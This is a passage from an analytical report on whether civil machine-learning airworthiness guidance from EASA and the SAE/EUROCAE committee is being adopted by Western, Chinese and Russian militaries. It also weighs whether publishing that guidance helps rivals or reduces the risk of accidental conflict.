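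The American system could still adopt the civil standard without much difficulty. A programme office that is already tailoring its methods of compliance could propose ARP6983 as one of them. Military programmes have adopted DO-178C in a similar way. Capdevila Llompart reports that programmes including the F-35 fighter and the KC-46 tanker require compliance with it. The Pentagon is represented on the joint committee, which suggests that it has at least some interest in doing the same for machine learning.

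The Army and Navy do not appear to have published comparable airworthiness guidance on machine learning, though they may have internal rules. Two Navy engineers, Sivapragas and Edwards, have written about the safety of AI in weapons programmes. Their field, system safety, covers hazards from the whole weapon and not just fitness to fly, so it may be better suited to target recognition than airworthiness is.

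### What has transferred so far

The table shows what Western military bodies have done with the main elements of the civil guidance. "Missing" means neither the civil texts nor the public military ones contain a settled method. Only the British and American entries describe official guidance from an airworthiness authority, and the rest describe recommendations or proposals.

| Element | Status | Western military position |
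|---|---|---|
| Review item for each project | Adopted as is | The UK uses a military version; the US Air Force tailors its own criteria for each aircraft |
| Fixed models from supervised learning | Adopted as is | The UK recommends them for early applications |
| Conventional monitors | Adopted as is | The UK recommends them; the European Defence Agency expects them to carry more of the assurance |
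| W-shaped process | Adopted as is for machine learning | The European Defence Agency extends it to symbolic AI; the US Air Force advisory does not mention it |
| Operational design domain | Adapted | The European Defence Agency expects it to change during a conflict |
| Safety assessment | Adapted | The UK considers risk to life for uncrewed aircraft; the Munich thesis would allow MIL-STD-882E |
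| Ethics | Adapted | The UK applies its defence ministry's principles; the thesis adds NATO's principles and the laws of war |
| Information security | Adapted, in proposals only | The thesis would add protection against poisoned data and deception |
| Human factors | Adapted, in proposals only | The thesis would add mission operators and combat displays |
| Approval of rapid updates | Missing | The European Defence Agency calls for incremental qualification but has no procedure |
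| Reinforcement learning | Missing | The European Defence Agency wants standards for it; EASA's guidance is still a proposal |
| Amount of evidence that is enough | Missing | Authorities settle it project by project |
| Harm from a wrong target label | Missing | Left to contracts and wider defence policy |

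## Evidence that China and Russia use the civil guidance

Chinese engineers read the Western civil guidance closely, and some check their own designs against it in papers about civil aircraft. A few of these engineers work for groups that also supply China's armed forces. Russian organisations had access to EUROCAE's working drafts until at least 2021, but this does not show that anyone used them.

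A citation is weak evidence of use, because engineers read many documents they never apply. A design checked against EASA's objectives is better evidence, especially if the designer also builds military aircraft. Only a military authority's rules or approvals would show that an air force relies on the guidance as doctrine. In the table, "not shown" means the question remains open.

| Evidence | China | Russia |
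|---|---|---|
| Engineers have read the guidance | Yes, in several papers | Access to drafts until at least 2021; reading not shown |
| Civil researchers have applied it to a design | Yes, in simulation | Not shown |
| Military suppliers have applied it | In civil research; military use not shown | Not shown |
| Military authorities have adopted it | Not shown | Not shown |

### A Chinese review of Western methods

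Dong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Research progress of AI-based avionics system certification for airworthiness compliance*, reviewed American and European work on certifying learned avionics. They work at the Civil Aviation University of China in Tianjin, which comes under the national regulator, the Civil Aviation Administration of China (CAAC). They reproduce the W-shaped process from EASA's 2020 report with Daedalean. They also reproduce the joint committee's machine learning lifecycle, citing the Statement of Concerns. They needed no special access, because anyone could already download the EASA report and buy the Statement of Concerns.

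They also adopt EASA's levels of automation and present them alongside a plan that COMAC, China's state-owned airliner manufacturer, described in 2020. The plan has three stages of intelligent flight: help for the crew until 2025, single-pilot flight by 2035 and full autonomy by 2050.

In their review, Dong and colleagues also propose their own certification framework, which largely follows EASA's, and assess the alternatives. They compare the W-shaped process with one from an American research consortium, the Aerospace Vehicle Systems Institute. The American process puts more emphasis on choosing the type of learning but does not explicitly require a check on independent data. They consider an FAA proposal called "overarching properties" promising but still too abstract to use. It would reduce certification to three claims: that the developer has defined the right function, that the system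 performs it correctly, and that anything else the system does causes no unacceptable harm.

Dong and colleagues also describe licensing a learned system much as authorities license pilots. The system might fly hundreds of thousands of simulated hours and thousands of real ones before approval, while its developers corrected the faults they found. This approach could appeal to an air force because it relies more on performance than on paperwork. But even 3,000 real hours without a failure would only support a claim that the system fails no more than about once per 1,000 hours, which is 100 times the rate allowed for a major failure. The count of failure-free hours would also restart after each correction.

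The review lists Chinese software for some of the technical work. Huawei's MindSpore and Baidu's PaddlePaddle, both frameworks for training models, have tools for explaining a model's outputs and testing its robustness. A Chinese developer could therefore carry out several of the activities EASA asks for without American software.

Three of the review's six examples of intelligent avionics are American or Boeing military projects. In a DARPA contest, software from Heron Systems beat an experienced fighter pilot in simulated dogfights. Boeing's "loyal wingman" drone made its first flight in 2021, and a Black Hawk helicopter flew for 30 minutes in 2022 with nobody on board. The other three are a NASA flight control system, an Airbus automatic take-off system and a Chinese uncrewed transport aircraft. The review also cites a US Air Force report on autonomy and a 2018 Chinese paper on AI avionics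 for fighters.

These choices show that the authors follow military work, but they are poor evidence of a military purpose. Few civil aircraft had flown with learned software by 2022, so a Western author would probably have picked similar examples. The grants that funded the review include a joint fund for civil aviation, and none is labeled as military.

### A design checked against EASA's objectives

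Three of the same authors later applied the guidance to their own design. In *An explainable decision-making method for resource allocation in IMA system*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning to train an agent for integrated modular avionics (IMA), in which many programs share a few computers. The agent decides where each program runs. Each program has a partition, which is a protected share of a computer's processing power and memory.

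The simulated aircraft had four processing modules divided into ten partitions, each with 1 GHz of processing capacity and 100 kB of memory. A partition drew 10 watts when idle and 25 at full load. The agent consisted of two small neural networks and trained for 80,000 steps. In the simulation, it did better than other learning methods and a "greedy" program that always takes the option that looks best at the moment.

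The paper explains the agent's choices using SHAP, which is based on a game-theory formula for dividing a reward fairly among players. SHAP adds the inputs one at a time, measures how much each changes the output, and averages the results over every possible order. Suppose the agent's score for a partition is 0.2 with no inputs, 0.5 with only the free processing capacity, 0.3 with only the free memory, and 0.8 with both. Processing capacity adds 0.3 if it comes first and 0.5 if it comes second, for an average of 0.4. Memory adds 0.1 if it comes first and 0.3 if it comes second, for an average of 0.2. The two averages add up to the full rise from 0.2 to 0.8.

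Liu and colleagues then compared their method with four explainability objectives from Issue 2 of EASA's concept paper and marked all four as met:

| Objective | What the developer must do |
|---|---|
| EXP-01 | List the people other than end users who need explanations, with their roles and expertise |
| EXP-02 | Say why each of them needs explanations |
| EXP-03 | Choose and document the methods of explanation |
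| EXP-04 | Design the system so that it can report how confident it is in its outputs |

SHAP alone would not satisfy EXP-04. In the example above, it explains why the score is 0.8, but it would give the same explanation if the choice were bad. Under EXP-04, a confidence figure has to come from measurements or an estimate of uncertainty.

Issue 2 doesn't cover reinforcement learning either, so the authors took objectives meant for other kinds of learning and applied them individually. An air force could do the same with any objective it found useful. But this work is far from certification, because the authors met only four of more than 120 objectives, in a simulation and by their own judgement.

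The reference list also includes "ARP6983 Draft 6B", dated June 2023, which the authors say they consulted online in January 2025. The committee first opened a draft to non-members in August 2025, and that was Draft 7. The authors may have seen a members' draft, but the entry has no working link and may refer only to SAE's public page for the project. They could also have learned about the committee's approach from a 2022 SAE journal article they cite, in which Fateh Kaakai, now one of the committee's chairs, and others described a development lifecycle for machine learning.

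### Adding requirements for a learned drone

Another Chinese team used the guidance as a starting point and added to it. *Intelligent avoidance airworthiness safety risk assessment of unmanned aerial vehicle* (Ma, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses systems-theoretic process analysis (STPA) to examine a drone that learns to avoid other aircraft through reinforcement learning. STPA treats an accident as a failure of control and is used to identify how each part of the system could contribute to it.

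The team identified 20 immediate causes, such as a large error in measuring distance or a monitor that fails to switch to the backup. It then traced the causes in the learned model to 18 possible mistakes in the model's development. For example, if the simulated airspace is too empty, training exposes the model to too few conflicts, so it may make bad decisions or fail in new situations.

The team also simulated many random encounters to find out how good the drone's sensors had to be. To meet the team's chosen airworthiness requirement, the drone had to detect other aircraft from more than 445 metres away, with a standard deviation in distance error below 0.43 metres. These figures apply only to the simulated drone and its learning algorithm, but an auditor can test a sensor against them more easily than against a general demand for robustness.

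Ma and colleagues compared the results with five requirements from existing airworthiness standards and found that their method covered all five and produced six new ones. The new requirements include showing that the model receives all the important changing quantities, that the reward still encourages safe behaviour in extreme situations, and that the motors can carry out every action the model may choose. Most of the six deal with features of reinforcement learning that hardly arise when a model learns from labelled examples.

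Chinese researchers are working on reinforcement learning before the joint committee has published its own gap analysis. The six requirements are so far one team's suggestions. The paper refers to civil drone rules, including a Chinese national safety standard from 2023 and a CAAC guide from 2022, but most of the new requirements would suit a military drone equally well.

Its reference list is also a reason for caution about "Draft 6B". The team cites EASA's 2021 concept paper, which anyone can download, but also an SAE report on AI use cases, which it dates to 2021. The SAE report appears to be the one that the committee has postponed to mid-2027. If so, Chinese authors sometimes cite committee documents that have not yet been published.

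### Authors who work for military suppliers

Four of the avionics paper's six authors work at the university in Tianjin. Ni Ye works for a COMAC flight test company in Shanghai, and Sun Zijing works at the Xi'an Aeronautics Computing Technology Research Institute. The institute belongs to AVIC, the state-owned group that builds most of China's combat aircraft, including the J-20 fighter.

At least one engineer in AVIC has therefore helped write a paper that applies EASA's objectives. The paper does not show what Sun contributed, what military work the institute does or whether anyone there uses the objectives for that work. Liu and colleagues also cite a 2020 Chinese study on rearranging a fighter's avionics in flight. The problem is similar because a fighter that loses a computer to battle damage also has to move programs to the remaining ones. The method could probably be applied to a fighter,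 and the EASA checklist could be used with it, but this is only a possibility.

Liu and colleagues acknowledge funding only from a "Ministerial-level Project" and do not name the ministry, so the sponsor could be civil or military. The 2023 review, by contrast, named its funds and gave grant numbers.

A second link is China Electronics Technology Group Corporation (CETC), a state-owned supplier of military radar and other electronics. *Research on Airworthiness Compliance Verification Methods for AI-based Systems* (Li, Song and Li, 2024) was written by employees of CETC's civil avionics business in Chengdu. It sets out a framework for trustworthy AI and lists "learning assurance", EASA's term, among its keywords. Its stated aim is to help design and certify civil aircraft. Parts of its abstract closely resemble that of the 2023 review, so the paper may draw more on that review than on an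 independent reading of EASA's guidance.

Groups like these could bring the guidance into military work without any official decision. An engineer who has learned to prepare evidence for a civil project can do the same for a military one. This is probably the most likely route, but outsiders would have great difficulty observing it because the group would not have to publish anything.

### Research on air combat

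If China's military researchers used the civil guidance, their papers on learned air combat might cite it. Xiong, Zhang and colleagues' 2025 paper, *Manned/unmanned aerial vehicle collaborative interpretable method for intelligent air combat*, is a good one to check because they want people to understand what the software does. They work at Northwestern Polytechnical University in Xi'an, a centre of military aviation research. They describe ten manoeuvres, from level flight to loops and barrel rolls, by how the aircraft's speed, direction and altitude change. These descriptions could help a pilot recognise what an uncrewed partner is doing.

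The journal's web page shows titles for only five of the paper's 29 references. Those five concern air combat, path planning and teams of crewed and uncrewed aircraft. None is about certification, but the other 24 may include EASA's guidance.

The visible titles show that the team does its own research on explainability, including a 2024 method for making learned combat decisions easier to interpret. Pilots need to understand such software whether or not a regulator requires it, so an interest in explainability is not evidence of EASA's influence. Words such as "robustness" and "generalisation" are not evidence either, because researchers use them throughout machine learning. More specific borrowings would be convincing, such as EASA's objective numbers, the W-shaped process or an ODD with the contents EASA prescribes.

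The two fields at least share a journal. The paper by Xiong and colleagues and the avionics paper both appeared in *Acta Aeronautica et Astronautica Sinica*. A combat researcher who reads the journal can find a worked example of applying EASA's objectives, in Chinese, without looking for European documents.

### China's civil policy

The CAAC has begun to plan its own standards. On 5 December 2025 it issued a policy on AI in civil aviation, which SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards policy, summarises in *China Issued Opinions on Promoting “AI+ Civil Aviation”*. The CAAC identifies 42 uses of AI in areas such as safety, flight operations, passenger travel and logistics. It wants to integrate AI into these areas by 2027 and extend its use by 2030, while improving the systems that govern AI and assure its safety.

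The policy also calls for a full set of AI standards for civil aviation, covering data governance, the interfaces between algorithms, performance, testing and certification. Pilot projects would later test these standards. SESEC stresses the CAAC's plans for data standards, which would cover collection, labelling and quality checks. These subjects overlap heavily with EASA's learning assurance, but SESEC mentions no European or American text as a model.

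Most of the uses in the summary, such as risk warnings, passenger services and better logistics, do not require a neural network on board an aircraft. Standards for data may therefore come well before standards for avionics that use machine learning. In the meantime, COMAC has a commercial reason to follow the European guidance, because it wants EASA to approve its C919 airliner. That motive could by itself explain much of the Chinese interest in EASA's texts, without any involvement by the air force.

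### Contacts through EUROCAE

EUROCAE has encouraged this interest. Its *Annual Report May 2018* (2019) describes a visit to China that included a workshop on developing standards. EUROCAE representatives met the CAAC, COMAC, AVIC and CETC, and EUROCAE called these and other meetings "a first step toward further cooperation". Its director general, Anna von Groote, later spoke at an avionics forum that AVIC's airborne systems company helped to host. According to Shine's *Experts highlight global cooperation in aviation technology*, she called such exchanges "crucial" and said that technically identical standards reduce trade barriers.

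Chinese membership has grown since then, and the Russian organisations on EUROCAE's earlier lists no longer appear. The middle row comes from EUROCAE's *Annual Report October 2020* (2021).

| Period | Chinese members | Russian members |
|---|---|---|
| 2018–19 | Aviation Data Communication Corporation, COMAC America, DJI, Shenyang AeroTech | GosNIIAS, Azimut, International Aero Navigation Systems Concern and others |
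| 2020–21 | The same four, plus Aviage Systems, COMAC BASTRI, the Shanghai Aircraft Design and Research Institute and ZTE | GosNIIAS, Azimut, International Aero Navigation Systems Concern, GLONASS Union and others |
| 2025 | At least 13, now including CETC Northwest Group, CETC Avionics and the China Academy of Civil Aviation Science and Technology | None of the four named above |

The 2025 list includes Aviage Systems, AVIC's civil avionics joint venture with the American company GE, but not AVIC. Aviage and CETC Northwest Group are full members, so they may read every working group's drafts, including drafts of ARP6983/ED-324. CETC Avionics is a limited member with access to only one group, which EUROCAE does not name.

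Membership does not show who works on the AI standard. EUROCAE's page for the group names only its leaders, who come from Airbus, Thales, Collins Aerospace and EUROCAE's own staff. Chinese engineers may take part, only read the drafts, or ignore them. Company lists are no more useful for assessing SAE's half of the committee, because engineers join it as individuals.

These contacts have an ordinary civil purpose. A European equipment maker that wants to sell to COMAC benefits if Chinese authorities accept the standards it already meets. The same contacts also let groups with military business ask what an objective means, which is often harder to learn than its wording.

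### Russia

GosNIIAS, the State Research Institute of Aviation Systems in Moscow, works on both civil and military aviation. EUROCAE listed it as a full member before the AI working group started in June 2019, and again in its report for October 2020 to May 2021. The institute could therefore have read the group's early papers, including drafts of the Statement of Concerns. The lists do not show whether it did, or whether it sent anyone to the group's meetings.

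By the end of 2025, GosNIIAS was no longer a member. EUROCAE gives no reason, but its outgoing president lists changes in membership and geopolitical tensions among the challenges of the previous three years. The timing suggests but does not prove a connection with Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022.

Losing membership ended Russian engineers' access to the committee's minutes and intermediate drafts, but not to EASA's free publications or the 2025 consultation, which Unmanned Airspace reported was open to non-members. None of this shows how Russian authorities intend to certify AI in civil or military aircraft.

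### Military rules and the precedent of DO-178

The British Military Aviation Authority named the civil texts in a public notice. A Chinese or Russian authority might keep a similar notice secret, so failing to find one, even after a thorough search, would be only weak evidence that none exists. Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 20% chance that a military authority has adopted the guidance, and a 10% chance that adoption would leave a public trace. If a full search finds no trace, the analyst should lower the 20% estimate only to about 18%.

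The history of conventional software is more informative, because both countries have already adapted Western civil standards into their own documents. The Interstate Aviation Committee, which certified civil aircraft in Russia for many years, issued KT-178, a Russian counterpart to DO-178. The revision letters match, so KT-178B corresponds to DO-178B. Another Russian guide, R-4754, corresponds to ARP4754.

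In 1996, China's aviation industry published HB/Z 295, which closely follows DO-178B. Chinese civil researchers now treat the Western documents as the normal basis for their work. Dong and colleagues describe DO-178C, ARP4754A and ARP4761 as recognised best practice. Like the joint committee, they begin by asking where these standards fail for machine learning.

China's armed forces also based their 2008 standard, GJB 5000A, on CMMI, an American model for judging how well an organisation manages its development work. Carnegie Mellon University developed CMMI with Pentagon support and published it openly. This is a direct precedent for a rival military rewriting a public Western text as its own rule. However, CMMI mainly concerns how an organisation plans and controls its work, so auditing against it takes less technical judgement than auditing learning assurance.

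These cases suggest that a national version usually comes after the original is finished. DO-178B appeared at the end of 1992, and China's version, HB/Z 295, followed about four years later. ARP6983/ED-324 is still a draft, so the lack of a Chinese or Russian edition in 2026 is almost no evidence of either country's intentions. If the committee publishes it at the end of 2026 and China takes as long as it did with DO-178B, a Chinese edition would appear around 2030.

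## What a rival air force gains, what it must supply itself, and whether this serves the publishing states

Chinese and Russian military engineers can use the civil guidance whether or not any military authority in either country has adopted it. The free texts give them a process that runs from the first description of a system to the installed software, and definitions precise enough to write into a contract. EASA's second concept paper adds more than 120 objectives and some examples of evidence that might meet them.

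The published guidance mainly saves time, because a newcomer can start from seven or eight years of other people's work. Some of the most useful results are negative. For example, an air force that reads the MLEAP summary can skip many of that project's inconclusive experiments on data and generalisation.

The vocabulary is the easiest part to copy and the least useful by itself. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) argues that people working on "AI safety" have borrowed terms such as verification and validation from safety engineering to justify claims that nobody can verify. It warns that this weakens long-established principles under which many AI systems would be too unsafe for military use. An air force could misuse "learning assurance" in the same way. A supplier's report could include an ODD, a W-shaped diagram and a table of objectives marked as met, even if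 the supplier had tested the system on only 200 images.

### What the documents leave out

The air force has to find its own operational data, which is scarce because of secrecy and because the enemy keeps changing. Of the two most likely rivals, Russia has been able to record Western-made vehicles and missiles in use in Ukraine. China has not fought a major war since 1979, so it has to rely more on exercises, intelligence images and simulation.

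It also needs instrumented test ranges, simulators that have been checked for accuracy, rigs that run the model on flight hardware, and an aircraft like the X-62A that can disconnect a learned agent safely. China and Russia have run large flight test centres for decades, so they would adapt existing facilities. Western air forces can also test equipment on one another's ranges where international agreements allow it. *Military AI Cooperation Toolbox*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, lists international test and evaluation agreements among the existing tools for working with allies.

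Engineers who have been through an approval are harder to replace. They know which weaknesses an auditor will look for, and when to stop arguing and collect more data. China has many such engineers for conventional software, because its civil regulator certified COMAC's C919 airliner in 2022. Hardly anyone has this experience yet with learned software at DAL C, since no authority appears to have announced an approval. The West's lead in experienced people is therefore smaller than its lead in published texts, but it will grow if Western authorities start approving products and keep the project files private.

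### An authority that can refuse

Certification also depends on an authority that can reject an aircraft. EASA's staff do not need the aircraft they assess, but in an air force the same chain of command may order the aircraft, judge its safety and send it into combat.

The United Kingdom learned how much this matters from a conventional aircraft. In September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan soon after mid-air refuelling, and all 14 people on board died. The manufacturer had prepared a safety case for the type, and an outside adviser had supported it. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found that the safety case missed the dangers that destroyed the aircraft, largely because the people who prepared it already assumed the Nimrod was safe. He called for an independent regulator, and the Military Aviation Authority opened the following year.

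Civil authorities can fail in a similar way. The FAA let Boeing's employees do much of the certification work on the 737 MAX and did not fully understand a flight control function that contributed to two crashes, in 2018 and 2019, which killed 346 people. A separate authority therefore does not guarantee safety, especially if it relies on the applicant to identify hazards.

War makes refusal harder. In *AI and International Stability* (2021), a report from the Washington think tank CNAS, Horowitz and Scharre find that the pressure to field new weapons quickly has been highest just before and during wars. They note that in the Second World War Germany moved money from proven weapons to jet engines, ballistic missiles and helicopters, none of which matured until after the war.

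Fielding a system early can still be the right decision. Suppose that during three more months of testing, an air force would lose 30 aircraft that a new learned system could have saved, but that an undiscovered defect in the system would lead to the loss of 100. Assuming the tests would find the defect and developers could fix it, the delay is worthwhile only if the chance of a defect is above 30%. Nobody can calculate that chance, so someone has to judge it. A programme office that wants the system may say 10%, while an independent reviewer with the same evidence may say 50%. If one commander controls both, the decision will probably rest on the lower figure.

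A weak authority can yield to pressure more easily when it reviews learned software than when it reviews conventional code, because the civil texts do not set how many test images are enough or how long a team must spend trying to deceive a model. The authority could accept 1,000 images instead of 38,000 and still record the objective as met. With conventional code, a reviewer who accepts code with no requirement behind it breaks a written rule.

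There is little public evidence about how often Chinese or Russian military authorities refuse an aircraft. Corruption in procurement is a bad sign, because an official who takes a supplier's money is unlikely to reject its product. In 2024 the Chinese Communist Party expelled Li Shangfu, a former defence minister who had earlier run the department that develops and buys military equipment, for giving and taking bribes.

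China can, however, regulate dangerous technology. Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist, told Schmidt Sciences, which supports his research, that China has a remarkable safety record in civil aviation and nuclear power and leads the world on many measures. The civil regulator could lend the air force experienced people. But the air force might not accept their refusals to approve systems during a war, and published guidance cannot ensure that it would.

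### The argument that openness helps the publishing states

The states that publish the guidance have an interest in how a rival's aircraft behave near their own. In April 2001 a Chinese fighter collided with an American surveillance aircraft near Hainan. The Chinese pilot died, the damaged American aircraft landed on the island, and China held the 24 crew members for 11 days. If a drone controlled by machine learning caused such a collision today, the Americans would also have to work out whether anyone had ordered the manoeuvre. Horowitz and Scharre expect such ambiguity to make crises harder to manage.

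The other danger is misidentification. A learned system that mistook a military aircraft for a threat and shot it down could start a war. In January 2020, a few hours after Iran fired missiles at bases in Iraq that housed American troops, an Iranian air defence unit made this mistake with a Ukrainian airliner leaving Tehran, killing all 176 people on board.

Imbrie and Kania (2019), in *AI Safety, Security, and Stability Among Great Powers*, argue that collaboration on AI safety and security can reduce both accidents and strategic miscalculation. In the early 1960s the United States set a precedent for helping an enemy make its weapons safer when it gave the Soviet Union the basic design of permissive action links, devices that prevent unauthorised nuclear detonation. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*,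 explain that the early devices were simple enough to describe without revealing sensitive information about the weapons. Unlike permissive action links, which do not affect a warhead's accuracy, better training data can make a targeting network more accurate.

Openness might help the publishing states even if the rival applied none of the objectives. Horowitz and Scharre fear that countries will field poorly tested AI because each believes the others are about to do so. The cautious advice in the British notice gives a rival some reason to think that the UK is not rushing. The reason is weak because a government can publish a rule and then secretly grant exceptions.

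A shared vocabulary could also support confidence-building measures, the steps states take to avoid a war neither wants, such as hotlines and rules for encounters at sea. Horowitz and Scharre blame the slow progress of such measures in cyberspace partly on the lack of agreed definitions. Military AI lacks them too. Modern Diplomacy's *Preventing Blind Trust* (2025) reports that unofficial US-China talks had still not produced an agreed glossary of AI terms by October 2025, and that the American side's terminology did not include "meaningful human control", which Chinese experts had begun to define.

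Experts have made more progress on testing. CNAS (2024) describes a paper on model practices for testing military AI that came out of nearly two years of unofficial discussion among academics. The American, Chinese and international delegations at earlier meetings included former officials, and the international delegation had members from Russia.

Governments have agreed on less. In February 2026 about a third of the countries at a summit on military AI supported a joint declaration, but neither China nor the United States did, according to Dawn's *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* (2026). *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) reports that the September meeting between Presidents Trump and Xi also ended without a formal AI agreement, although American officials had announced plans for an incident line on AI risk.

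EASA's terms would suit some of these purposes better than others. Horowitz and Scharre suggest marking drones to show how autonomous they are, but warn that a signal people trust but misunderstand could be at least as dangerous as no signal. EASA's levels are a ready-made scale for such markings. However, a weather drone and a drone armed with missiles would both be Level 3B if each could finish its mission alone, so a nearby pilot would learn little about the danger from the label.

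The operational domain of the whole system looks more promising. A state could announce one or two limits from it, such as a minimum distance from foreign aircraft, and keep the rest secret. Other states could check compliance by watching the drones, without access to the software. This would not necessarily stop incidents. The United States and China signed agreements on air and sea encounters in 1998 and 2014, but incidents between their forces continued, as Horowitz and Scharre point out.

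### The argument that it helps the rival fight

Supporters of cooperation acknowledge its main drawback. Imbrie and Kania write that cooperation may make machine learning more reliable and so let competitors deploy military systems more quickly and effectively. Horowitz and Scharre think each state would have to weigh whether an enemy's AI would be worse for it if reliable or unreliable.

Work on technology races helps to show when states neglect safety. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, model two states competing to build a dangerous military technology. Each state has a capability x and chooses a safety level s, the probability that its technology works without causing a disaster. Safety costs performance, so the state competes with a performance of k = x − s. Its chance of winning against a rival with performance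 k′ is:

P = e^(mk) / (e^(mk) + e^(mk′))

Here m measures how decisive a small lead is. If there is no disaster, the winner gets 1 and the loser gets 1 − η, where η is enmity, or how much a state minds losing. If there is a disaster, both get 0.

For two states that know they are equally capable, these formulas give a safety level of 2/(ηm), up to a maximum of 1. With m = 10 and the highest enmity, η = 1, each state chooses a safety level of 0.2 and accepts an 80% chance of disaster. With η = 0.2, each chooses full safety.

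Emery-Xu and colleagues expect η to be fairly low for a next-generation fighter, because losing that race is only slightly worse than winning it. They therefore doubt that states would cut many corners on safety, even against a bitter rival. If they are right, engineers' lack of knowledge will probably cause more crashes of a peacetime air force's machine-learning aircraft than haste will, and guidance can help supply that knowledge. In a war, a new aircraft may matter far more, which would raise η and give the air force more reason to ignore the guidance.

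In this model, states have or lack information about capabilities, not about ways of making the technology safer, so it does not settle whether to publish safety methods. EASA's documents contain no information about how good anyone's drones are. But the model's formulas can be adapted to show one possible effect of guidance. Originally, each unit of safety reduces performance by one unit. If guidance halved that loss, two equally matched states would choose twice as much safety, which in the most hostile case means 0.4 instead of 0.2.

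*Safety Not Guaranteed*, by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, reaches a less reassuring result by also letting states choose when to deploy a technology and how risky a version to use. Making a technology safer can lead a state to use a riskier version it would otherwise have avoided, an effect the paper calls risk compensation. Suppose one version of a drone has a 5% chance of causing a disaster and a riskier version has a 30% chance, so an air force uses the safer one. Better assurance then cuts the riskier version's chance of disaster to 12%. If the air force now finds that version acceptable and switches to it, the chance of disaster rises from 5% to 12%.

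If the air force had already been using the bold version, the same improvement would have cut the risk from 30% to 12%. This is why Stafford and colleagues find that safety research is more likely to reduce total risk when enmity is high, since bitter rivals are more willing to take the bold option anyway. Public guidance could therefore be more dangerous in a calm period, when it might lead a rival to deploy sooner, than in a war, when the rival would deploy regardless.

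Both models concern disasters that harm both sides, such as a war that starts by mistake. A rival's drone crashing on its own runway harms only the rival, so preventing that crash leaves the rival with one more drone.

Bucknall and colleagues compare kinds of cooperation by how much each might advance dangerous capabilities, favour a rival, expose secrets or create chances for sabotage. They consider shared protocols and standards one of the safer areas, because these usually record what all parties already know. They consider joint infrastructure and evaluations harder to do safely. They also think protocols that specify outcomes suit cooperation between governments better than protocols that specify actions.

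The civil guidance fits this description only in part. Chinese engineers could train a network without EASA's help, but a developer who has never had to justify a dataset to an authority will learn something from the guidance's objectives. The concept papers set out outcomes and also suggest ways to achieve many of them. Sabotage is less of a worry. Bucknall and colleagues note that states and companies sometimes steer standards towards their own interests, but regard Chinese misuse of the process as the exception.

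### Which parts prevent accidents and which improve weapons

The balance differs from one part of the guidance to another.

| Part of the guidance | Accidents it could prevent | How it could help in combat |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard assessment and DALs | Crashes and collisions from failures that engineers can foresee | Mainly by saving aircraft |
| Runtime monitors and backups | Flying into the ground, into other aircraft or outside a permitted area | Lets an air force use learned software sooner, before it fully trusts it |
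| Checks on the installed model | Errors introduced when converting the model | Makes any learned function more dependable, including targeting |
| ODD and data requirements | Failures in conditions the developer forgot | Better target recognition at night or in snow |
| Robustness and adversarial testing | Failures caused by glare, fog or sensor noise | Resistance to decoys and jamming |
| Human factors and explainability | Operators accepting a wrong output | Better decisions by operators |

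The publishing states benefit most clearly from the first two rows. A monitor that keeps a drone away from other aircraft protects those aircraft too, and does not help the drone find a target. The main drawback is that the monitor may let the rival fly learned software earlier, as the X-62A's safeguards did for the US Air Force.

The publishing states have most to worry about from robustness testing, because a rival's model that resists decoys makes their own decoys less useful. But the civil texts contain little about it, since EASA covers only attacks that affect safety. Most methods for attacking a model and training it to resist attacks come from openly published machine learning research, which would remain available even if EASA withdrew all its documents.

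The weakest part of the case for openness is the hope that it will reduce misidentifications. The civil method assigns DAL E, the lowest design assurance level, to a target recognition network that only advises an operator. A rival that followed the texts literally would therefore do almost nothing to prevent the error that the publishing states most want it to avoid.

Even a rival that applied learning assurance voluntarily could use the improvement in either of two ways. Suppose its network finds 90% of missile launchers and mislabels 4% of buses as launchers. After retraining it on better data, engineers can choose how confident the network must be before it reports a launcher. With a strict setting, it still finds 90% of launchers but mislabels only 1% of buses, while with a looser one it finds 97% of launchers and still mislabels 4% of buses. The publishing states would prefer the strict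 setting, but an air force at war may well choose the looser one, which the civil guidance would not prevent.

The publishing states therefore probably benefit from fewer collisions and fewer drones that stray or lose control, though the effect on attacks against wrong targets is likely to be small. The rival is also likely to deploy its aircraft somewhat faster and more dependably. Neither effect is likely to be large, since the rival must still supply the data, the people and the authority. If the publishing states mainly fear an accidental clash, openness looks like the better choice. A government that expects a deliberate war has less reason to welcome openness, because it would face more dependable aircraft and have less use for measures against accidents.

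### Whether restriction would work

That choice is largely theoretical for the civil texts. Anyone may already have copies of EASA's first two concept papers, so a restriction could affect only new documents, such as the final third issue and the published version of ARP6983/ED-324. Export-control rules mostly exempt published material, so governments would have to prevent these documents from being published.

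Civil aviation could not easily keep its standards secret. Manufacturers and their suppliers in other countries need to know what the manufacturer's authority will accept before they design a product, and foreign authorities need the texts too. If Airbus put a landing aid that uses machine learning in an airliner, the CAAC would have to accept it before Chinese airlines could fly the aircraft, and would want to see the standard it met. An EU-China agreement on aviation safety, in force since 2020, is meant to make such approvals easier in both directions. A secret standard would either defeat that purpose or have to be shared with the CAAC anyway.

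Restricting the guidance might also push China to write a separate standard sooner. Western manufacturers would then have to satisfy two sets of rules, and Western governments would lose a common vocabulary for talking about accidents.

States that publish their guidance freely do give up the chance to trade it for concessions. In *The IAEA Solution*, Stafford and Trager model such a trade, in which a leading state shares technical discoveries with a laggard in return for the laggard's agreement not to pursue one kind of technology. The publishing states could still offer help that the guidance doesn't contain, such as training for auditors, but arms regulations would probably prevent that for combat aircraft.

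Governments have a more realistic choice about whether to share military material they have not yet written. Breaking Defense (2025) published a proposal for the United States and its allies to share technical standards and best practices for testing military AI. They could keep some of this among themselves, especially secret test sets, methods for building decoys and records of successful attacks on a model. These would help a rival fight but do little to prevent an accidental war.

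The publishing states would gain more from showing a rival how they grade the harm from a wrong target label and what false alarm rate they tolerate near civilian aircraft. They could publish the method without revealing how any particular weapon performed. Horowitz and Scharre note that the United States already does something similar with its legal reviews of weapons. It encourages other countries to hold strict reviews but doesn't share its own findings on specific weapons.
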